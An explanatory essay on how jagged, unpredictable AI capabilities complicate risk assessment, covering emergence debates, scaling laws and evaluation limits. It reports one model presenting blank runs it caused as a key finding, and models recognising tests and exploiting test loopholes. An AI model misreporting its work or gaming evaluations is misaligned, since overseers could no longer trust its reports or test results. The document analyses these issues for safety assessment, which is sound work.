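# What jagged and unpredictable capabilities imply for assessing risks from advanced AI

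## What does it mean to say that AI abilities are jagged and unpredictable?

An AI model's abilities are jagged when its strengths and weaknesses across tasks differ markedly from those of a typical person. A jagged model may solve a problem that defeats most experts and then fail at a task that a competent office worker could do. Abilities are unpredictable in the sense that developers often cannot say before training which ones a model will have, and cannot list them all afterwards. Both traits make it harder to judge how dangerous a model is, because evaluators can run only so many tests, and the more uneven and surprising a model's skills are, the less evaluators can infer from the results about skills that nobody tested.

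OpenAI's recent models illustrate the unevenness. Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *TheoPhysEval*, collected 50 unpublished research calculations in theoretical physics. A typical one would take a world expert about a day or less, and a physicist from a neighbouring field considerably longer. GPT-6 Astra got 49 of them right in a single run, at an average cost of under $3. It had web search and could write and run code, but received no human hints. The graders first marked several more of its answers wrong, but when they checked with the experts who had supplied those problems, they found the mistakes were in the experts' own solutions. None of the five systems tested could solve the one problem that GPT-6 Astra got wrong. Twenty months earlier, Chung, Gao and colleagues (2025), in *Theoretical Physics Benchmark (TPBench)*, had found that their research-level problems were mostly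 unsolved.

GPT-6 Astra's successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, failed at the everyday work of a small research organisation. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, gave it and five other models tasks drawn from Epoch's own work. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none met the standard Epoch sets for its employees. An earlier round included GPT-6 Astra, the model with the near-perfect physics score. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that its output satisfied 65% of the items on which Epoch would judge a human employee. The paper classes that as a failed task, since Epoch would reject or revise such work from a person. In one assignment, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget (the amount of text a model may produce) so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer, and then presented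 those blanks as a key finding about the models' abilities.

The way the two groups chose their tasks exaggerates the contrast. Chandra and colleagues kept problems that models could solve, but included only problems with a checkable answer. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task once Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 could usually do it acceptably in one try. If Epoch keeps doing this, tasks will leave its test at about the time models start to pass them, and a score of "none" is partly a result of that rule. Still, both groups describe much the same pattern. Hong and colleagues found the models better at clearly defined tasks than at open-ended ones. Chandra and colleagues think, from experience rather than measurement, that current agents choose uninteresting problems and are poor at replacing a problem that is too hard with an easier one worth solving. Mowshowitz (2026), in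 *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, similarly complains that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems but struggles to work out what the user wanted.

### What a risk assessment does

To assess the risk from an AI model, an assessor first names a harm, such as an attack that shuts down a hospital's computers, and then asks what an attacker would need from the model to cause it. The attacker might need the model to find an exploitable flaw in the hospital's software. An ability that could enable severe harm is called a dangerous capability. The assessor tests the model for this ability and compares the result with a capability threshold, a level at which the developer has said stronger safeguards are required. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) contains these elements. It covers biological and chemical, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement capabilities, and includes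 tests for levels that the company calls "High" and "Critical" and chapters on threat models and safeguards.

Jaggedness makes test results harder to interpret, because an assessor has to infer from the tasks in the test how a system would perform on the tasks in a real attack. GLM 5.3, an open-weight model whose trained parameters anyone can download, came last of the five systems in the physics test when they had web access, solving 21 of 50 problems. Yet Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe a controlled test at Epoch in which GLM 5.3 built working attacks on six versions of the Firefox browser for about $1,000 each. It had the help of security patches that had not yet reached users, and worked backwards from them. Even so, an assessor who used the physics score to estimate GLM 5.3's general ability, and then used that estimate to predict its hacking ability,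 would have guessed much too low.

Unpredictability causes problems earlier, when assessors choose which abilities to test, because they won't write a test for an ability they haven't thought of.

### Uneven is one thing, unforeseen is another

Jaggedness and unpredictability can each occur without the other. A developer could in principle know how well a very jagged model does at every task, and then its unevenness would surprise nobody. Lee gives a small part of this information for one model in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*. On Epoch's capabilities index, which pools results from many benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), GPT-6 Astra scored 166 overall and a record 170 on mathematics, but only 164 on software engineering, where Fable 5.1 had 167. A model could also be equally good at everything and still surprise its developer by how good it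 was. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 174 on the same index, which Bogaart and colleagues note was above what the earlier trend for reasoning models would have predicted. That surprise was about an average, so it didn't depend on how even the model's abilities were.

Assessors may also not know what the next model will be able to do, which is a forecasting problem, or what the present model can already do, which is a search problem. The search problem has the advantage that the model already exists, so assessors can run as many more tests on it as they like.

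The word "jagged" comes from a 2023 field experiment by Dell'Acqua, Ethan Mollick and colleagues, in which AI help improved management consultants' work on some realistic tasks and worsened it on others that looked similar. Toner recounts in *Taking Jaggedness Seriously* that Andrej Karpathy then popularised the term. It is still in use, and Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* that Mollick now calls Fable 5.2 "jagged AGI" (artificial general intelligence).

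Much of the difficulty for users comes from not knowing where the weak spots are. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (Gans, 2026) illustrates this with a bridge whose supports stand for tasks the model gets right. The supports are alternately 2 and 8 metres apart, and the planks sag more on the longer spans. The average span is 5 metres, but a walker spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans, so the average span underfoot is 0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres. A benchmark average can overstate a model's reliability in the same way, if real tasks land in the gaps more often than the benchmark's tasks do. Gans treats making a model bigger as adding supports at the same rate everywhere. Doubling the supports shrinks the spans to 1 and 4 metres, which makes the whole bridge safer, but the walker still spends 80% of the crossing on the long spans. Reliability therefore improves without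 becoming more even. This result depends on Gans's assumption and would change if a developer put the new supports where the gaps were widest.

Toner gives more concrete reasons to expect the unevenness to last. Developers can train a model heavily on tasks where a computer can check the result, such as mathematics and code, because every attempt produces a clear reward signal. Nobody has an equivalent for business strategy or event planning. Models also need context, which is easier to supply for some tasks than others. A programmer can paste a code base into a model's input, but a university finance officer's job depends on several clumsy portals, partly outdated guidance documents, and knowing which colleague to ask. The physics calculations have answers a computer can check and context that fits in a model's input, while much of Epoch's office work lacks at least one of these. Toner acknowledges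 that the unevenness might fade, for example if AI systems start doing AI research and fix their own weaknesses.

### Putting a number on jaggedness

Morris, Altman and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) proposed an index of jaggedness in *Characterizing Model Jaggedness Supports Safety and Usability*. They compare a model with a sample of people, either ordinary adults or experts. They use a group because individuals are uneven too. A model whose strengths and weaknesses match the human pattern counts as smooth, however strong or weak it is overall.

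The calculation begins with the model's score x on each task. Subtract the human average μ and divide by the human standard deviation σ, a measure of how widely people's scores spread. This gives the model's distance from the average person in human standard deviations. Then clip it: anything above a limit C becomes C, and anything below −C becomes −C. In symbols, for task i,

z′ᵢ = max(−C, min(C, (xᵢ − μᵢ) / σᵢ)).

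The jaggedness index J is the standard deviation of these clipped scores over all N tasks, where z̄′ is their mean:

J = √[ (1/N) Σ (z′ᵢ − z̄′)² ].

J runs from 0, for a model that is equally far above or below people on every task, up to C. Without clipping, one enormous score would outweigh the others, and a task that no human can do could produce an infinite score. Morris and colleagues use C = 3 as an example, which corresponds to roughly the best one person in a thousand if human scores follow a bell curve.

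Their worked example compares two Gemini models on a mathematics competition (AIME 2025) and a set of visual puzzles (ARC-AGI-1). Human competitors averaged 6.24 on the competition, with a standard deviation of 3.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 13.20, which is (13.20 − 6.24) / 3.5 = 1.99 standard deviations above the human average. On the puzzles, people averaged 64.2%, with a standard deviation of 22.8 points, so the model's score of 41% is 1.02 standard deviations below the human average.

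| Model | Mathematics, in human standard deviations | Visual puzzles, in human standard deviations | Mean | J |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.99 | −1.02 | 0.49 | 1.50 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 2.29 | 0.47 | 1.38 | 0.91 |

With only two tasks, J is half the distance between the two scores. In the table, a distance of 3.01 gives a J of about 1.50, and a distance of 1.82 gives a J of 0.91.

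Gemini 3 Pro is the smoother of the two, and it is also the stronger, on both tasks. J fell because the model's weak skill caught up, while its strong one went on improving. So a falling J is no evidence that a model has become less capable of anything, harmful things included. (Morris and colleagues have their own views on what smoothness does to the danger, which a later section takes up.)

Clipping matters more for risk because it hides the size of spikes, which are skills in which a model is far stronger than its general level. Assessors most want to see spikes in dangerous skills. With C = 3, a model 4 standard deviations above human experts at finding software flaws gets the same score as a model 40 above them. The index can also fall when the gap between skills grows. Suppose a model scores 5 on one task and 0 on another, and its successor scores 10 and 1. The gap has grown from 5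 to 9, but after clipping, the scores become 3 and 0, then 3 and 1, so J falls from 1.5 to 1.0. Morris and colleagues concede that the ceiling is somewhat arbitrary and mention a measure based on medians as an alternative. An assessor could also look at the unclipped scores.

J also depends on the choice of baseline. In the Gemini example, the mathematics score is relative to experts, while the puzzle score is relative to people in general. Against ordinary adults, the mathematics score would probably reach the limit of 3, and J for Gemini 2.5 Pro would be about 2.0 instead of 1.5. J also measures differences, and one might prefer ratios. Doubling the supports on Gans's bridge halves the difference between long and short spans, from 6 metres to 3, but leaves the ratio at four to one, so whether the bridge has become less jagged depends on which measure one cares about.

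We can learn little about the Gemini models from this. Morris and colleagues say that two tasks can only illustrate a method, and they leave measuring real models to later research.

### Predictability and surprise in 2022

The standard account of unpredictability comes from an Anthropic paper written when GPT-3 was the best-known language model. *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* (Ganguli, Hernandez et al., 2022) argued that large models are highly predictable in one respect and highly unpredictable in others, and that this combination makes them hard to govern. It listed four features of these models.

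The general performance of AI models improves smoothly and predictably with scale. A scaling law is a fitted formula that predicts a model's average prediction error from its size, its training data and the computing power used to train it. For a language model, the error reflects how badly it guesses the next piece of text across a very broad collection of writing. The formula is a power law, in which the error is proportional to the computing power raised to a small negative exponent, and likewise for size and data. If the exponent were −0.05, every tenfold increase in computing power would cut the error by about 11%, at any starting point. This holds only if developers increase all three ingredients in proportion, since otherwise the scarce one limits the gain. When they did, the formula fit the measured errors closely over several orders of magnitude, and models with lower error also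 tended to do better on many practical tasks.

They called the second feature abrupt specific scaling. GPT-3 came in a range of sizes, measured in parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model. Versions with fewer than 6 billion parameters got three-digit addition right less than 1% of the time. The 13-billion version got it right 8% of the time, and the 175-billion version 80%. On a broad multiple-choice exam where guessing earns 25%, all versions of DeepMind's Gopher with fewer than 6 billion parameters scored under 30%, while the 280-billion version scored 60%. The next section covers the dispute over whether jumps like these are real or an effect of the scoring.

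A model's overall performance can improve smoothly even when its ability at a particular task changes suddenly. Ganguli and colleagues compare this to weather and seasons, since we can be confident that July will be warmer than January without knowing whether it will rain next Tuesday. The scaling law describes an average over a huge variety of text, and any single task makes up a tiny part of it. If addition made up one part in a million of that text, a model could go from hopeless to excellent at it while the average barely moved, and a developer watching only the average would have no warning.

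The other two features are open-ended inputs and open-ended outputs. A language model accepts any text on any subject, so an ability can go unnoticed until someone types the right request. The makers of the game AI Dungeon had adapted GPT-3 for fantasy role-play, but players found that with the right inputs they could get it to discuss anything. Outputs are hard to predict even for a given request. When the researchers asked an assistant with 52 billion parameters to say something offensive, it listed offences by other AI systems and invented some of the details. Some harmful tendencies do grow gradually, such as the toxicity of generated text, which rose smoothly with model size.

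The paper's most striking experiment tested how well language models could predict whether a defendant would reoffend. Courts in the United States have used a commercial program called COMPAS to score this risk, and the news organisation ProPublica had published COMPAS scores and reoffending records for more than 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida. Ganguli and colleagues gave language models of different sizes short written descriptions of defendants, taken from an earlier study of human judgement, and asked the models to predict who would reoffend. Larger models were more accurate. The largest, with 52 billion parameters, was right 63% of the time, compared with 66% for COMPAS.

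The largest language model was also biased in much the same way as COMPAS. One measure of this bias is the false positive rate for Black defendants divided by the rate for white defendants, where a false positive is someone predicted to reoffend who did not. Equal rates would give a ratio of 1. The ratio was 1.92 for COMPAS. For the language model, it was 1.5 when the description left out the defendant's race and 2.21 when it included race. The ratio alone makes the model look worse than it was, because even with race included, the model made fewer of these mistakes about both groups than COMPAS did. It wrongly flagged about 30% of Black defendants and 12.6% of white defendants, compared with 45% and 24% for COMPAS.

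Ganguli and colleagues say that nobody should use language models for this purpose. They chose such an objectionable application to make it obvious that a general-purpose model had picked up a harmful skill its developers had not set out to give it, and that nobody would have noticed the skill without testing for it. They think it likely that models have other skills of this kind whose harms are less obvious. The experiment is weak evidence for sudden jumps in ability, since accuracy climbed with size and the bias ratio rose smoothly from about 12 billion parameters. It is much better evidence that a skill can be available to anyone with a suitable prompt before anyone has looked for it, although this skill was rather poor, with accuracy three points below that of a mediocre commercial product.

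The paper argues that predictable gains in general performance encourage companies to build models whose specific abilities are hard to predict. A scaling law lets a company calculate roughly what a given improvement in general performance will cost, which makes a very expensive training run look like an engineering project with a known return. The company doesn't need to know which uses will succeed, because it earns its money on the average over many of them. But a single dangerous skill may be enough to cause harm, and the scaling law doesn't predict which skills will come with the next improvement. Ganguli and colleagues therefore expected more and more developers to build and release ever larger models while remaining very unsure what those models could do. They could not say how often abilities jump. Their impression was that it happened on a minority of tasks but was not especially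 rare, and they asked for a systematic study of when it happens and whether anything gives advance warning.

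## Do new abilities appear without warning as models grow?

Ganguli and colleagues had asked for a systematic study of sudden jumps in ability. Within months, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) gave a partial answer in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, collecting dozens of examples from several families of language models. They called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger models have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Scores for such an ability stay close to random guessing as models grow, then climb well above it past a certain size.

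One example is Word in Context, a test in which a model must decide whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. GPT-3 and DeepMind's Chinchilla did no better than chance, even at their largest sizes. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the problem, and suggested training a model of similar size that could read text in both directions. But Google's PaLM, which had the same basic design as GPT-3, beat chance at 540 billion parameters, after training with about five times the computing power used for the largest models that had failed. Even GPT-3's developers had therefore misjudged what it lacked. The next smaller version of PaLM had 62 billion parameters, so it is unclear how abruptly the ability appeared between those sizes.

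On TruthfulQA, a set of questions chosen to trip up GPT-3, DeepMind's Gopher stayed at chance until its 280-billion-parameter version scored more than 20% above chance. But an assessor can't assume that an ability will appear at the same size in every model. On 14 tasks from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, PaLM beat chance with 62 billion parameters, while GPT-3 was still near chance with 175 billion. Wei and colleagues suggest that better training data may be one reason for the difference.

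Wei and colleagues also found a sign that the jumps were less sudden than they looked. On six "emergent" BIG-Bench tasks, they measured the models' prediction error on the correct answers. Among small models, this error fell as size increased, even though the usual scores stayed flat. The larger of these models gave the right answer more probability, but not yet enough to produce it. Wei and colleagues did not think this settled the matter, because they could not use the falling error to predict the size at which the score would start to rise.

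### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023), argued that many of the jumps come from the metric, the rule that turns a model's outputs into a score. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Suppose its prediction error per token falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, as the power law (N/c)^α, where c is a positive constant and α is negative. The probability that it gets a token right is then

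p = exp(−(N/c)^α),

which rises smoothly too. If an answer is L tokens long and the metric gives credit only when every token is right, the model's score is about p^L. A metric that counts wrong tokens instead gives about L(1 − p). For an answer of ten tokens:

| Probability of getting each token right | Chance that the whole answer is right | Expected wrong tokens |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.1% | 5 |
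| 0.8 | 11% | 2 |
| 0.95 | 60% | 0.5 |
| 0.99 | 90% | 0.1 |

The all-or-nothing score rises by 11 points between the first two rows, where p rises by 0.3, but by 49 points between the second and third, where p rises by only 0.15. A small test makes the jump look even sharper. On 100 questions, the first model would score zero about nine times in ten, so it would seem unable to do the task. The calculation assumes that a mistake on one token doesn't make a mistake on the next more likely. Schaeffer and colleagues concede that this is false, but their curves still resembled the published ones.

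Schaeffer and colleagues then rescored real answers from four GPT-3 models, ranging from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit numbers. When only fully correct answers earned credit, the larger models seemed to acquire these skills suddenly. When they scored the same answers by how many tokens would have to change to make each one correct, the improvement was gradual. They also generated more test questions and found that even the small models got some right, more often than chance would explain.

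On BIG-Bench, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only if the output exactly matches the expected text, and the other only if the model gives the correct option a higher probability than any other. The 92% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the tasks used those two metrics. If nearly all of them did, nearly all the claimed abilities would appear under those metrics regardless of the cause.

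Rescoring the same tasks is better evidence. Google's LaMDA models showed jumps on some multiple-choice tasks, but the jumps disappeared when Schaeffer and colleagues switched to the Brier score. For a question with two options, the Brier score is the square of the gap between 1 and the probability the model gives to the right option. A model that moves from 0.45 to 0.55 goes from wrong to right under the usual metric, while its Brier score only improves from about 0.30 to 0.20. Schaeffer and colleagues also created jumps by changing the metric. They trained small networks to reconstruct images, and the error fell smoothly as the networks grew. When they counted only the images whose error was below a cutoff, the ability to reconstruct images seemed to appear suddenly.

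### What the smooth curve is worth as a warning

In Stanford HAI's *AI’s Ostensible Emergent Abilities Are a Mirage* (2023), Schaeffer suggests that we can perhaps stop worrying that a bigger model will be unpredictably dangerous. If artificial general intelligence arrives, he says, "we should be able to see it coming." The research paper behind the article is more cautious. It argues that some claimed emergent abilities are artefacts, but expressly does not claim that language models can't have real ones.

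The derivation removes one reason for alarm, since a sudden rise in a score need not mean a sudden change inside the model. But some harms are all-or-nothing. A ten-step attack on a hospital's computers may achieve nothing if the attacker completes only nine steps, so the sharp metric is the one that matters to the hospital. Wei made a similar point about arithmetic in Quanta Magazine's *How Quickly Do Large Language Models Learn Unexpected Skills?* (2024), arguing that only the right answer counts.

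An assessor could still use the smooth curve to forecast p and then calculate p^L, but small errors in p become large errors in p^L when the task is long. Suppose an attack takes 100 steps and the assessor expects the next model to get each one right with probability 0.98. The forecast chance of success is 13%. If the true probability per step is 0.99, the actual chance is 37%.

Repeated attempts increase the risk. The weakest model in the table gets a ten-token answer right about once in a thousand tries. An attacker who can try a thousand times, and can tell when an attempt has worked, would have a 62% chance of at least one success if the tries were independent. So a model that scores zero on a 100-question test may already be dangerous if failed attempts take little time or money and go unnoticed.

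Even when an ability improves gradually, assessors get no warning unless someone measures it. Ganguli and colleagues found that accuracy at predicting reoffending rose gradually with model size, but nobody knew this until the team tested it. Assessors also have to choose the right metric. Tianshi Li, a computer scientist at Northeastern University, told Quanta Magazine that emergent abilities remain unpredictable in this sense, because Schaeffer and colleagues don't explain how to tell in advance which metrics will show a jump, or when.

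### Why test scores remain hard to predict

Schaeffer's later work also weakens the reassurance. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues, 2024) examined five families of models on twelve multiple-choice benchmarks and calculated, for each question, how closely the models' scores correlated with the computing power used in training. On ARC Challenge, a set of science questions, the researchers first scored each model by log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability it gave to the correct answer out of everything it could have written. About 90% of the questions had a correlation above 0.75. Only 40% did when the score was the correct answer's share of the probability among the listed options.

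Multiple-choice scores are hard to forecast because they depend on how a model divides probability among the wrong options. On a question with four options, a model might give the correct answer a probability of 0.4. It answers correctly if it spreads the remaining 0.6 evenly, giving each wrong option 0.2, but incorrectly if it puts the whole 0.6 on one of them. At any given probability for the correct answer, the probability on a wrong option can vary by orders of magnitude. Averaging over many questions doesn't cancel out this variation, because a shift between two wrong options only affects the score if one of them is close to beating the right answer.

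The Brier score had made LaMDA's jumps disappear, but it did not make scores easy to forecast, because it also depends on the probability a model gives to the wrong options. This particular mechanism is specific to multiple-choice tests and doesn't apply to real attacks, which have no list of options.

Irregular results are common on other benchmarks too. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, reexamined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on 18 (39%). On the rest, scores fell as models improved, rose and fell, followed no trend, were too noisy to use, or jumped. Small changes to an experiment could also change the pattern. On a test of common sense, one research group's models improved smoothly, while another group's went up and down. Both groups had trained on the same collection of text, but they had used different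 model designs and numbers of answer choices. These were small models, and Lourie and colleagues think better methods may yet fix the problem.

Developers predict test scores more accurately from a model's general prediction error than from its size. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) describes evidence that models with equal prediction error have similar abilities even if their sizes and designs differ, provided they learned from the same data. Models trained on different data can have similar prediction errors but different abilities. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, a survey by Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci (2025), recounts an experiment in which researchers adapted Meta's Llama 2 to other languages, including Basque. They trained one version only on text in the new language and another on text that included 20% English. The two versions had almost identical prediction errors in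 the new language, but their test scores differed by up to seven points. The version trained without English had largely lost its ability to learn from examples in its prompt, which its prediction error did not show.

### Jumps that survive a change of metric

Berti and colleagues are unconvinced that emergence is a mirage. They object that counting wrong tokens is a strange way to measure arithmetic, because a model that answers 2724 instead of 9724 gets only one token wrong but is off by 7,000. They also point out that the GPT-3 curves look smoother partly because Schaeffer and colleagues plotted them on a logarithmic scale, where a rise from under 10% to nearly 100% takes up little space. The first objection matters less to a forecaster, who only needs a measure that starts changing early, than to someone who wants a reliable calculator.

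Experiments with continuous metrics give better evidence for real jumps. Berti and colleagues describe work by Du and colleagues, who trained models with up to 32 billion parameters and still saw abrupt improvements on some benchmarks under the Brier score. Gu and colleagues mixed invented biographies into ordinary web text. Models below a certain size memorised almost nothing from the biographies, even after seeing each fact thousands of times, while models above that size began to learn them. The jump appeared in the prediction error itself. It happens because a model has limited capacity and uses it where it reduces error most, so it doesn't learn rare facts until it has capacity to spare. Gu and colleagues could also predict how often a fact had to appear before a model of a given size would learn it, which shows that a real jump can be predictable.

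Chance also affects whether a model gains an ability. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) describes experiments on small models with identical settings but different random seeds, the numbers that fix a model's starting values and the order of its training data. On an addition task, the models at many sizes split into one group that had learned to handle longer sums and one that had not. According to Berti and colleagues, the researchers trained 200 to 250 models at each size, and the share that succeeded rose smoothly with size.

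Suppose 20%, 50% and 80% of training runs produce an ability at three successive model sizes. A developer that trains one model of each size has a 64% chance of seeing the ability first appear in the second or third model and remain in any larger one, which looks just like a sudden jump. Developers of the largest models can rarely afford to repeat a training run, so they can't easily tell whether a smaller model lacks an ability because of its size or by chance.

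Muşat (2024), in *Mechanism and Emergence of Stacked Attention Heads in Multi-Layer Transformers*, offers a theoretical counterexample to the mirage claim. The task is to follow a chain of D links, as in "Bob lives with Alice, Charlie lives with Bob, where does Charlie live?" Under some simplifying assumptions, Muşat proves that this takes at least log₃(2D) layers, the successive stages through which a model processes its input. A model with fewer layers can't solve the problem under any metric. The theorem shows that a task can be out of reach for a small model, but not how large a model must be to manage it, because it gives only a minimum and Muşat expects real models to need more layers. In his experiments, models trained without easier intermediate tasks failed with any number of layers he tried.

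### Forecasting when an ability will appear

If at least some jumps are real, assessors need ways to predict them. Berti and colleagues describe a method by Snell and colleagues, who give small models extra training on a task and use the results to estimate when larger models will manage it without that training. The method can predict this for models up to about four times larger. That would not have been enough to predict the jump on Word in Context, where PaLM used about five times the computing power of the largest models that had failed.

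Howe (2026), in *Capability Emergence Can Be Forecast*, looked inside models for advance signs of a new ability. He studied induction heads, components that continue repeated patterns. If B followed A earlier in a text, an induction head predicts B the next time A appears. Before one forms, a model usually develops a simpler component that keeps track of the previous token. Howe trained 30 two-layer models that differed only in their random seeds, and counted it as a warning when the simpler component reached a set strength. The ability to copy repeated patterns followed a median of 975 training steps later, or about 15% of the training run. Prediction error was equally good at ranking the runs by when they would acquire the ability, but it gave only 50 steps' notice.

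Howe then tested his rule, unchanged, on new models. Induction appeared within the predicted interval in all ten runs with a wider model and in nine of ten with a new artificial language. He also built models that could never develop induction, to check for false alarms. The rule gave none until he designed a language in which the simpler component was useful on its own. It then gave a false alarm on all ten models that could not develop induction. He eliminated the false alarms by requiring an early change in the model's behaviour as well as the internal sign.

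Howe's forecast is impressive, but an induction head is a very small part of a model. It also has a known precursor, whereas nobody knows what to look for inside a model before it learns to find exploitable software flaws, a task that probably draws on many components at once. Howe learned the usual delay from dozens of nearly identical runs, but a company training its largest model has only one. The delay also depends on the training method, and more than doubled when he halved the learning rate, which controls how much a model changes at each step. It stayed at roughly the same fraction of the time the ability took to appear, but Howe doesn't know whether this fraction holds for other abilities or designs. He suggests that developers deliberately train models that can't acquire a given ability, so that they can measure how often their alarms are false.

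### Progress that comes after pre-training

Most of this dispute concerns pre-training, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Developers now get much of their progress from post-training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts problems and receives a reward for success. A graph of ability against pre-training scale doesn't show the effect of post-training. Two models with the same pre-training can differ greatly in ability if only one was later trained on a particular skill.

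Post-training also follows some regular patterns. *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025) fits success rates to an S-shaped curve. As developers use more computing power, the success rate rises slowly, then quickly, then levels off. The fits were stable once the researchers left out the earliest part of training. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) reports that models with lower prediction error after pre-training also did better after a given amount of reinforcement learning, and that this relationship became more regular as the amount grew. Prediction error after pre-training therefore gives some indication of what a model will be able to do later.

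But the S-shaped curves come from 1,000 held-out problems from the same collection as the training problems. They predict how much a model will improve on problems of the same kind. An assessor also wants to know how mathematics training affects a model's hacking skill, and which skills the developer will train next.

A recent leap in hacking ability may have come from such a decision. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 and found it a step up from earlier models, which had already been improving quickly. Two years before, the best models could barely complete beginners' tasks. Mythos Preview could carry out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks when the testers told it to and gave it access. In *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), Beren Millidge, guessing from outside the company, suspects that most of the gain came from reinforcement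 learning on cyberattacks rather than a larger pre-training run. It is also not clear that Mythos Preview was unique. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) notes the sceptics' point that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 matched it on a range of cybersecurity benchmarks.

If Millidge is right, outsiders who extrapolated from model size would have had little warning, but Anthropic would have known that it was training the model to attack computers. In such a case, the easiest way to forecast a new ability is to ask the developer what it is training its models to do.

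Developers also increasingly let a model reason at length before it answers, which uses more computing power on each run. Wei and colleagues could plot each model as a single point, with one amount of training and one score. But a reasoning model's score also depends on how much it is allowed to write, as the blank answers in GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment showed. Longer reasoning can weaken the p^L argument too, because a model that checks its work can correct a wrong step before it ruins the answer. An assessor who measures p from short answers may then underestimate how well the model does on a long task, and a user with a larger budget may find abilities that the assessor never saw.

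## Can testing and forecasting reveal a dangerous ability in time?

Governments meeting at Bletchley Park, England, in November 2023 commissioned a scientific report on the risks of advanced AI. The interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI* (2024), chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, described AI abilities as difficult to estimate reliably and found no consensus on how to predict progress.

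Bengio (2025) added a note to the first full edition of *International AI Safety Report* about o3, a model OpenAI announced after the report had been written. o3 did much better than any earlier model on some of the hardest tests of programming and scientific reasoning. On a test of abstract reasoning, it achieved a breakthrough that many experts, including Bengio, had until recently thought out of reach. There was no public information about how well it handled open-ended work. Bengio concluded that policymakers would often have to weigh the benefits and risks of coming advances without much scientific evidence.

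In the second full edition of the International AI Safety Report, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) describe an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may lock in measures that don't work, while one that waits for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. The report also describes AI abilities as "jagged", because the best systems reached gold-medal standard on International Mathematical Olympiad questions but struggled to count the objects in a picture or recover from basic errors in a long task. Bengio, Clare and colleagues thought progress up to 2030 could plausibly slow, continue at the same rate or speed up dramatically.

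In January 2025, o3 was hard to assess mainly because few people had tried it. By February 2026, the tests themselves had become less trustworthy. Bengio and colleagues report that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use and to exploit loopholes in the tests, so a dangerous ability could go undetected before release. This widens the evaluation gap, the failure of test results to predict reliably how useful or risky a model will be in real use. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reports that, in about 29% of transcripts from the main set of behavioural tests, the model's internal workings showed signs that it was considering whether it was being tested.

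### What a test result leaves open

Jaggedness would make test results less informative even if no model ever recognised a test, because skill at one task does little to predict skill at a similar one. CyberGym, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software. Mythos Preview scored 83%, compared with 67% for its predecessor, Claude Opus 4.6. ExploitGym, a follow-on benchmark, tests whether a model can turn known flaws into working attacks. *Measuring LLMs' ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that Mythos Preview succeeded on 157 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks and Opus 4.6 on 15. Someone who had seen only the CyberGym scores would have expected a moderate improvement, but Mythos Preview succeeded on about ten times as many ExploitGym tasks as Opus 4.6.

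A stronger model can also be worse than a weaker one at a particular dangerous skill. Anthropic found that Mythos Preview did well on all but one of its automated tests of knowledge relevant to known biological weapons. The exception was a test of evading the screening of DNA orders, on which it did worse than both Opus 4.6 and the smaller Claude Sonnet 4.6.

Assessors can't cover this variety by testing everything. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) divides elementary tasks alone into 23 abilities, and its finished benchmark has only eight questions on causal reasoning and none on structural analogies. Dangerous abilities are harder to list and take much longer to test.

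When a model fails a test, the cause may be poor elicitation, meaning the prompting, tools and extra training that testers use to bring out its best performance. Anthropic's tests on the Firefox browser show how much the set-up can matter. The company gave its models a collection of known flaws and asked them to build working attacks. When it removed the two most exploitable flaws, which should have made the task harder, Sonnet 4.6 did better. From a few transcripts, Anthropic suspects that Sonnet 4.6 had recognised the two flaws as promising but could not use them. Without them, it explored the others more thoroughly. Its original score therefore understated what it could do.

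An average over many skills can hide unusual strength in one of them, just as a scaling law can hide a jump in a model's ability to add numbers. *HumanSightBench* (2026), a benchmark of visual perception, compares eight models on 21 abilities. GPT-6 Astra came first outright in 11 of them, but Qwen-3.8-Max led in five and Seed-Evolving in two. Models with similar overall scores could have different strengths.

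Testers also run each test a limited number of times. Suppose a model fails all 50 tries at a task. If the tries are independent and its true success rate is p, the probability of this is (1 − p)⁵⁰, which drops to 5% when p is about 5.8%. So at 95% confidence, the tester can only rule out success rates above about 6%, and an attacker who can keep trying may need a much lower rate than that. To bring the limit down to 0.1%, the tester would need about 3,000 tries without a success.

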